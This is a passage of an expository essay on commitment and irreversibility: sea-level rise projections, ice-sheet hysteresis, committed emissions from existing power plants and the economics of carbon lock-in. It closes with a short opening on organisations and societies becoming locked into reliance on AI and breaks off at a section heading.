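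Under very high emissions, the likely range of sea-level rise by 2100 is 0.63 to 1.01 metres. Including poorly understood processes widens that range to 0.63 to 1.60 metres. The effect is much larger by 2150, when including them widens the range from 0.98 to 1.88 metres to 0.98 to 4.82 metres. Under low emissions, these processes make little difference this century.

No part of the projection for 2300 has more than low confidence. Under very high emissions, the sea would rise by up to about 4 metres if the ice sheets kept losing ice at their 2100 rate. Expert judgements give 2.4 to 6.3 metres, and the model that includes collapsing ice cliffs gives 9.5 to 16.2. From all the evidence, Fox-Kemper and colleagues report 1.7 to 6.8 metres without cliff collapse and up to 16 with it. For low emissions they report 0.3 to 3.1 metres. The top of that range is about ten times the bottom, so under the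 IPCC's guidance on precision it is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Leaving out the wider range would mislead people who need to guard against a bad surprise. "Likely" allows up to a 16% chance that the rise will exceed the top of the range, which is a lot for someone designing a nuclear plant or a city's flood defences. Describing the uncertain processes also helps scientists see where to look for early warnings. Fox-Kemper and colleagues point to Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica, which at its present speed would retreat onto deeper bedrock within about 30 years. Signs of a faster collapse could appear there within a few decades.

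The wider range also has a weakness, because its top depends heavily on one line of modelling. Nauels, Gütschow and colleagues (2019), in *Attributing long-term sea-level rise to Paris Agreement emission pledges*, observed that the cliff hypothesis rested on a single study, in which simulated ice shelves began to fail at temperatures well below those that other models and satellite data suggest. They used the hypothesis only for a sensitivity test.

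### Dividing the rise among emitters

That 2019 paper has the same lead author as the later study behind the 0.29-metre estimate, and its main purpose was to divide the commitment among the countries that caused it. The researchers counted all greenhouse gas emissions since 1750, plus what governments had pledged to emit up to 2030 under the Paris Agreement, and set emissions to zero after that. A simplified climate and sea-level model gave a rise of 105 centimetres (66% range 79 to 135) above the 1986–2005 average by 2300.

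The projections stop at 2300, as in the 2025 study, because longer simulations are lacking, particularly of Antarctic ice flowing into the sea. That date is also late enough for differences in near-term emissions to show. Emissions from 2016 to 2030 add about 8 centimetres to sea level by 2100 and 20 by 2300, so stopping at 2100 would have missed more than half of their effect by 2300.

To find a country's share, Nauels and colleagues removed its emissions from the pathway, ran the model again and subtracted the new result from the original. They did this for the five largest emitters, once counting emissions from 1991, after the IPCC's first report in 1990, and once from 2016, after governments adopted the Paris Agreement. The table shows the resulting sea-level rise in 2300, in centimetres.

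| Emitter | Emissions 1991–2030 | Emissions 2016–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| United States | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| European Union (28 members) | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| India | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Russia | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| All five together | 26.2 | 11.8 |

The separate shares add up almost exactly to the joint figure. Subtracting each emitter's emissions in turn can be unfair when early emissions make later ones more damaging, but in this case, with warming that peaks at around 1.5°C, it hardly matters whose emissions the researchers remove first. The result depends far more on how they model Antarctica. In the test with collapsing ice cliffs, the five emitters' joint share for 1991–2030 rises from 26 centimetres to 41.

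The starting date also affects how responsible each country looks, and modeling can't determine which date is fair. China's share of the rise is about one and a half times that of the United States if the count begins in 1991, and more than twice as large if it begins in 2016. A count from 1750 would presumably attribute more of the rise to the United States and Europe, which burned coal on a large scale much earlier.

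About 21 of the 105 centimetres come from changes in water stored on land, not from emissions. Nauels and colleagues projected this part by extending an estimate of groundwater use into the future. It is the same in every pathway, so it cancels out when they subtract one pathway from another and doesn't affect the country figures. However, it lowers the percentage of the total rise attributed to emissions. They report that emissions between 1991 and 2030 account for 44% of the rise by 2300, but the share is about 55% if the water stored on land is left out.

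### Whether to publish a number for 2300

A 2019 study estimated that emissions up to 2016 had committed the world to 84 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2300, with a 66% range of 66 to 109. Four more years of emissions should have raised the estimate, but the 2025 study put the rise from emissions up to 2020 at 29 centimetres, about two thirds lower, and the two ranges do not overlap. The Sixth Assessment had cited the 2019 estimate, as a likely rise of 0.7 to 1.1 metres, when it first reported a commitment from past emissions.

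Some of the gap has identifiable causes. The 2019 figure includes the 21 centimetres of land water, and its baseline is about a decade earlier, which adds two or three centimetres. The 2019 model also held the heating effect of the gases constant after 2100, although with zero emissions the carbon dioxide in the air would have kept falling. The calculation thus switches partway through from assuming zero emissions to assuming something like constant composition, which should raise the figure. The rest of the gap presumably comes from how the two models treat the ice sheets and the ocean.

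Someone who doubts the value of multi-century figures could cite this example. The number looked settled because it came with a range, a probability and the IPCC's endorsement, but six years later it was about a third as large. Journalists and politicians tend to drop the confidence label when they repeat a number, so the public may remember the metre and later conclude that the scientists exaggerated. Most coastal planners also do not need the figure. A council raising a sea wall to last until 2055 can work from the present rate of ice loss.

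But leaving out later centuries is also a mistake, because most of the effect of today's emissions comes after 2100, and omitting it counts it as zero, which is certainly wrong. Mengel and colleagues found that each five-year delay in the peak of carbon dioxide emissions raises the median estimate of sea-level rise in 2300. Engineers are already making decisions that reach past 2100, which is why the Sixth Assessment extended its main projections to 2150. Small islands that ask large emitters to help pay for protection also need some estimate of how much rise each emitter caused.

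The two studies by Nauels and colleagues agree more closely on how much sea-level rise each year of emissions adds than on the total rise. In the 2019 study, each year of emissions between 2016 and 2030 adds about 1.4 centimetres to sea level in 2300. The 2025 study gives about 0.8 centimetres for each year of the 2020s under roughly current policies. These estimates differ by a factor of less than two, while the totals differ by a factor of three. Governments deciding how much to emit need to know the added rise more than the total. For 2300, the added rise is also easier to defend publishing than the total, provided that the stopping assumption and the confidence label appear next to it.

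## What "irreversible" means

Sea-level rise can be called irreversible only over a stated period, because ice sheets have shrunk and regrown many times in the last 800,000 years, and the sea fell whenever they grew. *Challenges related to Sea-level Rise and ways and approaches to address them* (2026), a report by the UN Secretary-General to the General Assembly, refers to the "irreversible nature" of the rise. Climate Analytics summarises the report as finding that the rise so far is "essentially irreversible" on human timescales. The IPCC has specified the period in two different ways.

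### Two definitions

Two IPCC glossaries define when a "perturbed state", a condition into which something has pushed a system, is irreversible. In the *Annex III Glossary* (2018), part of the Fifth Assessment, the state is irreversible if natural recovery takes "significantly longer" than the system took to reach it. In the *Glossary* for the Sixth Assessment, it is irreversible if recovery takes "substantially longer than the time scale of interest".

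Under the Fifth Assessment's definition, a change is irreversible if recovery takes much longer than the change itself took. Under the Sixth's, it is irreversible if recovery takes much longer than the period that matters to whoever is asking. The Fifth's glossary also gives a timescale of interest, centuries to millennia, but does not compare the recovery time with it.

The toy sea from the simple equation shows how the two can differ. It has a response time of 800 years and gains 0.2 metres in its first 75 years. Suppose the climate then returns at once to a state whose equilibrium sea level is the starting level. The sea takes 800 years to lose 63% of what it gained. That is more than ten times as long as the rise took, so the rise is irreversible by the Fifth Assessment's definition.

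Now suppose the warmth lasts until the sea has risen about 2.2 metres, 95% of the way to its equilibrium, which takes 2,400 years. If the climate then returns to its starting state, the sea needs another 2,400 years to lose 95% of that rise. Recovery takes no longer than the change did, so this rise is reversible under the same definition, even though a rise of 20 centimetres is irreversible.

The Sixth Assessment's definition avoids this odd result. Both rises are irreversible for a city planning the next 100 years, but neither is for a geologist studying the last million years. The drawback is that irreversibility now depends on the period chosen as well as on the sea, so a claim that a change is irreversible is incomplete without the period. The older definition captures whether a system recovers more slowly than it changed, as ice sheets do, and the newer one does not.

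The older definition is also broad. The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014) quotes the Fifth Assessment's use of it. The IPCC concluded that most aspects of the climate change caused by carbon dioxide are irreversible because the gas stays in the air for so long.

Both definitions count only recovery "due to natural processes". If people removed carbon dioxide from the air, temperatures could fall much sooner than they would naturally, and a change that counts as irreversible might then be undone. The qualifier fits ice better than it would fit an insurer's claims department, which has no natural process for regaining adjusters it has lost.

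Outside these glossaries, researchers use "irreversible" less carefully. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a systematic review, distinguishes a relative use, tied to a scale of time or space, from a categorical one, in which something has ended permanently. The United Nations report uses the word in both senses. Sea-level rise is irreversible in the relative sense, because sea level would eventually fall again. The loss of an archaeological site to erosion, which the report also calls irreversible, is categorical.

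### Why ice sheets shrink faster than they grow

Most of Greenland's ice rests on rock above sea level. The ice is so thick that its surface is high up, where the air is very cold. When the surface melts, it sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster and lowers it further. Allan and colleagues call this the elevation–mass balance feedback. Once the surface is low enough, the ice can go on shrinking until none is left, even if the climate warms no further.

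In Antarctica the main danger comes from the sea. Much of the ice in West Antarctica rests on a bed below sea level, and in many places that bed gets deeper towards the interior. The place where the ice lifts off the bed and begins to float is the grounding line, although in practice it is a zone and not a sharp line. The retreat then proceeds in steps:

1. Seawater melts the ice near the grounding line and thins it.
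2. The thinned ice floats off the bed, so the grounding line moves inland.
3. The bed is deeper there, so the ice at the new grounding line is thicker.
4. Thicker ice flows into the ocean faster, so the ice sheet loses more than before.
5. Unless snowfall makes up the loss, the ice thins again and the grounding line moves further inland.

Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability. Where the bed is flat or slopes down towards the ocean, retreat stops when the warming stops.

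The evidence is stronger for the surface-lowering feedback than for the Antarctic one. Air gets measurably colder with height, so surface lowering is hard to dispute, although its speed is uncertain. The Antarctic process depends on the shape of the rock beneath kilometres of ice, how much warm water reaches the grounding line, and the floating shelves that hold the ice back. Allan and colleagues write only that it "is thought to drive" rapid retreat. The process also responds to ocean temperature, and the ocean cools more slowly than the air, so a fall in global temperature might take a long time to reach the ice.

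Growth has a feedback too, because snow that spreads over new ground reflects more sunlight, which cools the region and lets snow settle further out. Snow and ice can reflect about 80% of sunlight, compared with about 30% for the planet as a whole. But an ice sheet cannot grow faster than snow falls on it, and cold air holds less moisture, so the cooling that lets the ice spread also reduces snowfall.

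Dates in the IPCC glossary imply that the ice took about 95,000 years to build up and 14,000 to melt. The last warm period ended about 116,000 years ago, the ice reached its greatest extent about 21,000 years ago, and the sea was near its present level by about 7,000 years ago. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit helped set the pace in both directions, so the ratio of nearly seven to one is not purely a property of ice.

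If people keep melting the ice sheets for the rest of this century, Allan and colleagues expect the loss to take thousands of years to reverse, even if the air cools this century or next. They call the loss irreversible because modern societies can plan only for decades or centuries. This is the Sixth Assessment's definition with H set to that planning horizon.

### Thresholds and the way back

A system has hysteresis if it does not retrace its path when its driver is reversed. A toy ice-sheet model with made-up numbers shows how surface lowering produces hysteresis.

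Picture a dome of ice 3 kilometres high. Air cools by 6°C for each kilometre of height, and the dome keeps its ice as long as the summer air at its surface stays below freezing. If θ is the summer temperature at sea level and h the height of the dome in kilometres, the dome survives when

θ − 6h < 0

A dome 3 kilometres high therefore survives until θ reaches 18°C. If the dome disappeared, snow would not settle on the bare ground until θ fell below 0°C. At any temperature between 0 and 18°C, there could be either a tall dome or no ice at all, depending only on the past. The gap is smaller for real ice sheets, because their low edges melt first and Greenland has mountains where snow can last, but it exists for the same reason.

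The toy model also shows that the longer an overshoot lasts, the more cooling it takes to stop the melting. If θ rises to 19°C, the surface of the dome warms to 1°C and begins to melt. If θ drops back to 17°C while the dome is still 2.9 kilometres high, its surface is at −0.4°C and the dome survives. If θ drops to 17°C only after the dome has sunk to 2.5 kilometres, its surface is at 2°C and keeps melting unless θ falls below 15°C.

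Garbe, Albrecht and colleagues (2020) looked for such gaps in *The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet*, using a full ice-sheet model. They warmed a simulated Antarctica slowly enough to keep the ice close to balance, then cooled it again and compared the two paths. At around 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, West Antarctica eventually lost part of its ice through marine ice sheet instability. Between 6 and 9°C, surface lowering became the main cause of loss, and the continent lost more than 70% of its ice. Each degree of warming eventually raised the sea by 1.3 metres up to 2°C, by 2.4 metres between 2 and 6°C, and by about 10 metres between 6 and 9°C.

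When Garbe and colleagues simulated cooling, West Antarctica did not regain its present extent until the world was at least 1°C colder than in preindustrial times. Ice lost at about 2°C of warming thus returned only after about 3°C of cooling, which no climate policy aims for. However, they used a single model, and their thresholds describe where the ice ends up after thousands of years, not what happens if the world spends 50 years above 2°C and then cools.

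Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023) tested that situation for Greenland in *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*. They ran two ice-sheet models, varying the peak temperature, the final temperature and the speed of warming and cooling. They put the threshold for abrupt loss between 1.7 and 2.3°C above pre-industrial levels. Even after a peak of 6°C or more, most of the loss could be avoided if the temperature came back below 1.5°C within a few centuries. The sea could still rise by up to several metres in the meantime, and that much cooling would require people to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than anyone has so far.

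The world is close to the lower end of that range. Long-term warming has reached 1.4°C, according to Carrier Management's (2026) report on a United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) study. It would peak at about 1.8°C in the best case, just inside the range that Bochow and colleagues found for Greenland, and could reach roughly 2.6°C under current policies, which would exceed that range. IIASA's *UN report urges immediate action on overshoot* describes the path that UNEP recommends, which is to start cutting emissions immediately, including methane, reach net zero, and then remove more greenhouse gas than people emit until warming is back below 1.5°C.

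Returning to 1.5°C may not be enough to protect the polar ice sheets. Inside Climate News' *Paris Agreement Target for Warming Won't Protect Polar Ice Sheets, Scientists Warn* covers a study that combined evidence from past warm periods, measurements of ice loss and projections for the coming centuries. Chris Stokes, one of the researchers, argued that even after an overshoot it is important to know how far the temperature would have to fall to be safe again. Hysteresis makes this harder to work out, because the temperature at which lost ice regrows can be well below the one at which the loss began.

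The main dispute over West Antarctica is whether the ice sheet has already crossed its threshold. Van den Akker, Lipscomb and colleagues (2025), in *Present-day mass loss rates are a precursor for West Antarctic Ice Sheet collapse*, pointed out that many models do not reproduce the ice sheet's current rate of mass loss. They set up two models that did and held the present climate constant, and the simulated Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers eventually collapsed.

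Two companion papers from 2023, both called *The stability of present-day Antarctic grounding lines*, are more cautious. In the first, Hill and colleagues slightly perturbed the grounding lines in several models and found no sign that the present retreat is already self-sustaining. In the second, Reese and colleagues held today's climate constant for much longer and could not exclude an irreversible retreat of the glaciers in the Amundsen Sea region, where Thwaites is. The three results are compatible if the ice has not yet crossed the threshold but would do so if present conditions lasted. In that case, cooling the ocean in time could still prevent irreversible retreat. If van den Akker and colleagues are right that today's losses are the early stage of a collapse, there is less time to do this, or perhaps none.

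### Four words that are easy to confuse

People who write about sea level often use "committed", "irreversible", "unavoidable" and "self-sustaining" as if they meant the same thing. A committed change still happens after its driver stops. An irreversible change takes far longer to undo than the period of interest. An unavoidable change happens under every course of action someone has considered. A self-sustaining change is driven by its own effects, so it can continue even when the original driver is partly reversed.

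The table applies the four words to four parts of the system, with 100 years as the period of interest for "irreversible".

| | Committed | Irreversible over 100 years | Self-sustaining | Unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean heat | Yes | Yes | No | Some further warming |
| Mountain glaciers | Yes | Large ones mostly, small ones less so | Mostly no | Some further loss |
| Greenland | Some loss | Yes | Above a threshold | Some loss, but not collapse |
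| West Antarctica | Some loss, collapse disputed | Yes | Probably, where the bed deepens inland | Collapse disputed |

Ocean warming is the clearest case of a change that is irreversible without being self-sustaining. Warm water does not make itself warmer, but the deep ocean responds so slowly that it starts to lose heat only about 2,000 years after emissions stop.

Mountain glaciers are committed to losing 39% of their 2020 mass if the temperature stays where it is, but many would recover sooner than an ice sheet. A glacier that adjusts to a new climate within a few decades could regrow within decades if the climate cooled enough. A retreating glacier usually ends up on higher, colder ground, where it can settle at a smaller size.

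Greenland's ice loss can become self-sustaining, but Bochow and colleagues found that a collapse can be avoided even after the threshold has been crossed, if cooling comes soon enough. West Antarctica is the hardest case to classify. The United Nations report warns that the collapse of Thwaites Glacier could cause a "rapid and irreversible" rise of more than half a metre. The term "irreversible" is well supported, since the ice would take thousands of years to return, but modellers disagree about whether the collapse is also committed.

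The word "unavoidable" deserves the most suspicion because writers tend to drop the condition attached to it. The same report cites the World Meteorological Organization as saying that a rise of at least half a metre is unavoidable under emissions consistent with the Paris Agreement, but elsewhere it calls half a metre "inevitable by 2100" without that condition. It also quotes the IPCC's likely range for very low emissions, 0.28 to 0.55 metres by 2100, most of which is below half a metre. The two figures may be measured from different starting dates, but the report doesn't give one for the half metre.

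### Slowing a rise that cannot be undone

An irreversible rise can still be fast or slow. The toy sea starts rising at 2.9 millimetres a year. If the climate cools enough to lower the sea's equilibrium level from 2.5 to 1.5 metres, the rate drops at once to 1.6 millimetres a year. The sea does not fall, but it now takes about 760 years to reach one metre instead of about 340. If the equilibrium level fell below one metre, the sea would never reach that height.

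Cooling also helps after an ice sheet has passed a threshold. When the toy dome has sunk to 2.5 kilometres and θ is 19°C, its surface is 4°C above freezing. Lowering θ to 17°C reduces that to 2°C and roughly halves the rate of melting, though it does not save the dome.

NASA's sea-level team applies the same distinction to the real ocean in *Sea Level Rise Under Overshoot*, a report that follows UNEP's framework. NASA's summary of the report, *The Seas Will Keep Rising, Even If the Planet Cools* (2026), projects a further 10 to 15 centimetres of rise by 2050 whatever happens to emissions. After that, how much more the sea rises depends on the peak temperature and how long the world stays near it. Even if the planet cooled quickly, sea level would not fall for centuries.

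The figure for 2050 is easy to check by extending the curve that Hamlington and colleagues fitted to the satellite record, which gives a rise of about 13 centimetres between now and 2050. NASA rightly describes the satellite record as an independent check on climate models, but thirty years of measurements can test only the near-term part of the projection. The claim about later centuries depends on ocean and ice models, including the disputed ones for West Antarctica.

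Emissions greatly affect how fast the sea rises. Climate Analytics reports projections that the rate will pass 10 millimetres a year by the end of this century, more than double the present rate. In the scenarios of Mengel and colleagues in which the temperature slowly falls, the sea rises by 2 millimetres a year or less in the 2290s. In both cases the sea is still rising, and it does not return to its old level for thousands of years.

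The United Nations report therefore treats emissions cuts as a way to slow the rise, and urges governments to keep any overshoot "as limited in magnitude and duration as possible". It calls for emissions 43% below their 2019 level by 2030 and 60% below by 2035. It warns that adaptation alone cannot keep up if warming is high. A town that can raise a sea wall or move its wells inland in 50 years may fail to do so in 15.

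Speed matters most where people have little room to retreat. In Fiji, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands, rising seas and other effects of climate change are already forcing communities to relocate. Sea level around these low-lying Pacific states has risen more than 15 centimetres in three decades, over twice the global average. If a village loses its land, the loss is permanent for the people who lived there, even if the sea goes down again in 5,000 years. A slower rise would give the remaining villages more time to decide whether to build defences or move.

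## Commitments that rest on human choices

Researchers also count as a commitment the carbon dioxide that a power plant will emit if it runs until its usual retirement age, an amount that is fairly predictable. A government can prevent some of these emissions by ordering the plant to close, but it has no comparable way to restore Greenland's ice. The size of this commitment therefore depends partly on the machines and partly on their owners' decisions.

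### One coal plant

Four numbers determine how much a plant still has to emit:

remaining emissions = capacity × use × emission rate × remaining life

Capacity is the power the plant delivers at full output. Use is the plant's actual output over a year as a share of the most it could produce. The emission rate is the carbon dioxide released per unit of electricity, and the remaining life is the number of years until the owner closes the plant.

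Davis and Socolow (2014), in *Commitment accounting of CO2 emissions*, give averages for coal plants built between 2000 and 2012. A plant with a capacity of one gigawatt would produce 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year at full output. The average plant runs at 44% of that, or 3.85 million megawatt-hours, and emits 1,090 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each one. That makes 4.2 million tonnes a year, or 168 million tonnes over the 40 years that Davis and Socolow assume a plant will run. (They give 167 million, a difference of rounding.)

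Suppose the plant is 12 years old, about the average for coal plants in India in 2018. It has already emitted 50 million tonnes, the realised change, and has 118 million left to emit. The table shows how the remaining amount depends on what the owner does next.

| From year 12, the owner | Emissions still to come (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| runs the plant to age 40 as usual | 118 |
| closes it at 30 | 76 |
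| keeps it to 40 but cuts its use to 30% | 80 |
| cuts its use to 30% and closes it at 30 | 52 |
| keeps it running to 50 | 160 |

An annual emissions report would show 4.2 million tonnes this year whether the owner planned to close the plant after 30 years or 50. Davis and Socolow therefore propose recording all 168 million tonnes of the plant's expected lifetime emissions in the year it opens, then subtracting each year's emissions as they occur. If the owner closes the plant earlier or later than expected, the accountant corrects the entry.

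They stress that "committed" does not mean inevitable. The stopping assumption is that nobody builds more fossil-fuel equipment, while owners run existing equipment for as long and as hard as similar equipment ran in the past. The count needs no separate time horizon because it ends when owners retire the last machine.

### Adding up the world's machines

Davis, Caldeira and Matthews (2010), in *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure*, made the first worldwide estimate of the commitment from existing equipment. They noted that earlier researchers had quantified only the physical commitment. They calculated that existing equipment would warm the planet to about 1.3°C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2060 if nobody replaced it. Davis and Socolow then looked at power plants alone. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing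 energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, repeated the estimate for all energy infrastructure with data up to the end of 2018.

| Study | Equipment counted | As of | Emissions still to come (billion tonnes) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, Caldeira and Matthews | All | 2009 | 496 | 282–701 |
| Davis and Socolow | Power plants | 2012 | 307 | 192–439 |
| Tong and colleagues | All | 2018 | 658 | 226–1,479 |

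In the 2018 count, electricity accounts for 54% of committed emissions, industry for 25% and transport for 10%. Industry and road transport emit about the same amount each year, but vehicles last only about a third as long as factories, so they have much less left to emit.

The evidence is best for power plants. Davis and Socolow used a database of about 92,000 generators, and their model matches the International Energy Agency's figures for annual emissions to within 9% from 1985 onwards. Tong and colleagues had no ages for factories outside China, so they assumed that these match the ages of power plants in the same region. In China, where they did know the ages of cement kilns and blast furnaces, those ages were similar to the ages of power plants. This supports the assumption, but the evidence comes from only one country.

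Comparing totals from different studies can mislead, as it did with the two estimates of sea-level rise by Nauels and colleagues. The 2010 study put the remaining emissions of power plants at 224 billion tonnes, and Davis and Socolow put them at 307 billion three years later. When Davis and Socolow recalculated earlier years with their own method, they found that the total was growing by only 7.7 billion tonnes a year. Three years of growth at that rate explains about 23 billion of the 83 billion difference. The rest presumably comes from changes in method, including longer assumed lifetimes.

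It is more useful to compare the growth of the commitment with each year's emissions. Around 2011, averaged over five years, new power plants added about 21 billion tonnes of future emissions a year while existing ones emitted 12 billion. The commitment therefore grew by about 9 billion tonnes a year, and the ratio of growth to emissions was about 0.8. If people built nothing new and closed every plant on schedule, the ratio would be −1. Between 1991 and 2011 it averaged −0.3 in the United States, where the commitment was slowly shrinking, and 3.1 in China, where the commitment was growing by about three times annual emissions. Worldwide, the commitment did not fall in any year from 1950 to 2012.

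### Who decides how long a plant lasts

Owners usually close a power plant because running, repairing or upgrading it costs more than it earns, and seldom because it has broken down. The assumed lifetime is therefore a forecast of business decisions.

Davis and Socolow chose a lifetime of 40 years after examining 5,841 generators that had already closed. Half of the coal generators among them had closed by the age of 32, but that figure is probably too low because it excludes generators that are still running. They also found that, since 1950, closures after 40 years had added 13 billion tonnes to the total commitment and earlier closures had removed 7 billion, which is little compared with the 629 billion tonnes that all those plants were expected to emit. So 40 years describes the past well, but it is a weaker guide to a future in which solar power undercuts coal or governments tax carbon.

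The result depends heavily on how long equipment is assumed to last. The 307 billion tonnes would fall to 98 billion if power plants lasted 20 years and rise to 578 billion if they lasted 60. Tong and colleagues found that changing the life of power plants and factories by five years changes the total for all equipment by 70 to 100 billion tonnes, and that changing their utilization rate by nine percentage points has about the same effect. With 20-year lives and 20% utilization, the world total drops to around 200 billion, though they think owners would then probably not recover their investment. Better measurements would hardly narrow this range, because owners have not yet decided when to close their plants.

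Early closure matters because people can emit little more carbon dioxide without exceeding climate limits. Tong and colleagues' 658 billion tonnes of committed emissions exceed the 420 to 580 billion that people could still emit from 2018 with a 50 to 66% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. To stay within that range without capturing or removing carbon dioxide, owners would have to close power plants and factories before they were 25 years old or run them at less than 30% of capacity. Other researchers, whose study they cite, started with a slightly larger figure, 715 billion tonnes, but still argued that the world could stay at 1.5°C if people also made deep cuts in other causes of warming. The two groups disagree far more about how much people can still emit than about how much the machines will emit.

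Cancelling a planned power plant is easier than closing an existing one. Two studies using 2016 data estimated that proposed coal plants would emit about 150 and 210 billion tonnes. By the end of 2018, developers had cancelled so many of these plants that Tong and colleagues put the figure at around 100 billion. This reduction did not require closing any existing plants.

The assumed lifetime also affects which countries appear to hold the commitment. In 2018 the average coal plant was 11 years old in China and nearly 40 in the United States. Under the 40-year rule, the average American plant had almost nothing left to emit. If it stayed open for another ten years, it would emit as much as a new plant does in its first ten, but the estimate would not include those emissions until someone corrected the assumed lifetime.

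### Why old machines stay

Owners can close plants whenever they like, but they rarely do so early. One possible explanation comes from Unruh (2000), who argued in *Understanding carbon lock-in* that technologies and institutions grow up around each other until both are hard to replace. Cars need roads, filling stations, mechanics and highway agencies, and the people who provide these then have a reason to want more cars. Unruh calls such a combination a techno-institutional complex and describes the resulting lock-in as persistent, though not permanent.

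Unruh draws on the economist Brian Arthur, who argued in 1989 that a worse technology can win if it gets ahead early. This happens when there are increasing returns, meaning that a product becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Unruh gives four reasons why adoption might have this effect. Makers spread their fixed costs over more units, they get better with practice, buyers grow confident that the product will last, and networks such as filling stations serve each user better as more people join.

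A toy example with invented numbers shows how increasing returns lead to lock-in. Steam and petrol cars cost the same. Half of all buyers would pay $300 extra for steam, and the other half would pay $300 extra for petrol. Each car sold makes the next car of its kind worth $100 more to any buyer, because there are more mechanics and fuel stops. At first, people buy the kind they prefer. But if more petrol lovers happen to buy early and petrol gets four sales ahead, its lead is worth $400, and even steam lovers choose it. From then on everyone buys petrol, although the two cars started out equally good.

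Economists call this path dependence because the outcome depends on the order of early events. Reversing the outcome also gets steadily more expensive. When petrol is four sales ahead, a subsidy of just over $100 would persuade a buyer who prefers steam to choose it, but when petrol is 20 sales ahead, the subsidy has to exceed $1,700.

The contest between car engines around 1900 looked somewhat like this. In 1885 petrol engines seemed the least promising option because they were noisy, dirty and dangerous. They benefited from very cheap fuel, which was then a hazardous by-product of making kerosene, but Unruh also points to chance events, such as the closing of the horse troughs where steam cars took on water.

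Some economists doubt that lock-in explains much. They argue that if cleaner machines saved money, people would already use them, so the machines must have costs that engineers overlook. Unruh replies with cases where people kept finding new savings. A British government study in 1980 found cost-effective ways to reduce the energy used per unit of economic output by 20%, and after the country had made those savings, a study in 1990 found another 20%. These cases are good evidence that people leave savings unused, but weaker evidence for lock-in, since firms may not have looked for the savings.

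Seto, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Lock-In*, distinguish lock-in through equipment, institutions and habits, and argue that each reinforces the others. They think lock-in is an unintended effect of building equipment such as coal plants, whereas people deliberately design laws and agencies to be hard to change. Those who gain from a rule also use the money it brings them to defend it.

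The same process can favour clean technology. In Germany, a law that rewarded investment in renewable power created an industry with its own lobby. Conventional power companies tried and failed to get the law overturned. Investors took this as a sign that the policy was safe and put in more money. Seto and colleagues therefore treat lock-in as neutral in itself, and call carbon lock-in bad only because it blocks a change that people want.

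### The price of changing course

For an ice sheet, scientists can estimate how long a reversal would take and how much cooling it would need. For a power plant, they can also estimate what a reversal would cost. *Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson et al., 2015) uses that cost as one of four measures of lock-in. The other three are how long the equipment lasts, how much more it will emit than the equipment people would buy on a low-carbon path, and how much larger its market share is than on that path.

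Their measure of cost is the carbon price, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide, at which it would pay to replace a machine early. For a coal plant and a wind farm that emits nothing, the price is

p = (L − M)/E

L is the full cost of a unit of electricity from the new wind farm, including construction. M is the cost of running the existing coal plant, mostly fuel, and E is the carbon dioxide the plant emits per unit. The cost of building the coal plant does not appear because closing the plant cannot recover it.

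Suppose, for illustration, that the wind farm costs $63 per megawatt-hour, and that the coal plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run and emits 1.09 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The gap is $33, so wind matches coal at a carbon price of about $30 a tonne. Now suppose that building the coal plant added $35 per megawatt-hour. Before it was built, choosing coal would have cost $65 in total, so wind would have been cheaper without a carbon price. Building the plant raised the carbon price needed to make wind competitive from zero to about $30 a tonne.

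Closing the one-gigawatt plant in the earlier example after 30 years instead of 40 avoids 42 million tonnes of emissions. If avoiding each tonne costs $30, replacing the plant's electricity for those ten years costs about $1.3 billion more than letting it run.

Erickson and colleagues put the average price at about $30 a tonne for coal plants, $20 for gas plants and more than $1,000 for petrol and diesel cars. Seto and colleagues cite the same work as giving up to $100 for coal, perhaps because they had the most expensive cases in mind. Cars have the highest price per tonne, even though they last far less long than coal plants, because a replacement car is expensive and saves only a modest amount of fuel. It is cheaper to wait for a petrol car to wear out, which takes about 15 years.

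Tong and colleagues reached a similar ranking by comparing the value of equipment with its committed emissions. Power plants and factories account for more than three quarters of committed emissions but less than a quarter of the $22 trillion value of the world's emitting equipment. Transport accounts for about two thirds of the value but less than a tenth of the emissions. Since the two groups used different methods, their agreement makes it more credible that closing power plants early is the cheapest way to reduce the commitment.

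The prices are less reliable than the ranking. Erickson and colleagues used the replacement's expected cost halfway through the old machine's life, which for a 40-year coal plant built in 2015 means 2035. If wind in the example above fell to $50 per megawatt-hour, the price would drop from $30 to $18. They consider gas the most uncertain case because gas prices fluctuate and experts disagree about its place in a low-carbon future.

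Their estimates of excess emissions depend even more on assumptions. They calculated that coal plants built between 2015 and 2030 would emit 200 billion tonnes more than a 2°C path allows. To get this figure, they compared that path with 6DS, a scenario that would eventually bring 6°C of warming and that the International Energy Agency then regarded as the world's current course. Current policies now lead to less than half that warming, so the estimate is probably too high.

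The price also leaves out who bears the loss. Closing a coal plant early may leave its owners with debts they cannot repay, and they will resist. Michael Lazarus, one of the researchers, says in Marion Davis's *Q&A* (2015) that lock-in and stranded assets like these are two sides of the same coin. He adds that few countries had a carbon price of even $30. In the same piece, his colleague Sivan Kartha explains that the more people invest in long-lived fossil fuel equipment, the more powerful the interests defending it become.

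Erickson and colleagues tried to measure this resistance using market share. Coal would supply 44% of electricity in 2030 on the high-carbon path and 23% on the low-carbon one, which gives it a score of 1.9. The score is easy to calculate anywhere, but it is a crude measure of political resistance. One coal plant that employs most of a small town can be harder to close than several near a big city.

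## What handing decisions to AI can lock in

An organisation that hands decisions to AI can get stuck, as a town with a coal plant can, though it is less obvious what it is stuck with. It may be unable to leave one supplier, or unable to work without any AI. A whole society could get stuck if the people in power used AI to keep their position, or their values, in place permanently. All three are lock-in, because past choices have made the present arrangement very slow or difficult to leave. But the three kinds call for different remedies, and the evidence for each differs greatly.

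### A firm that can switch supplier in a week

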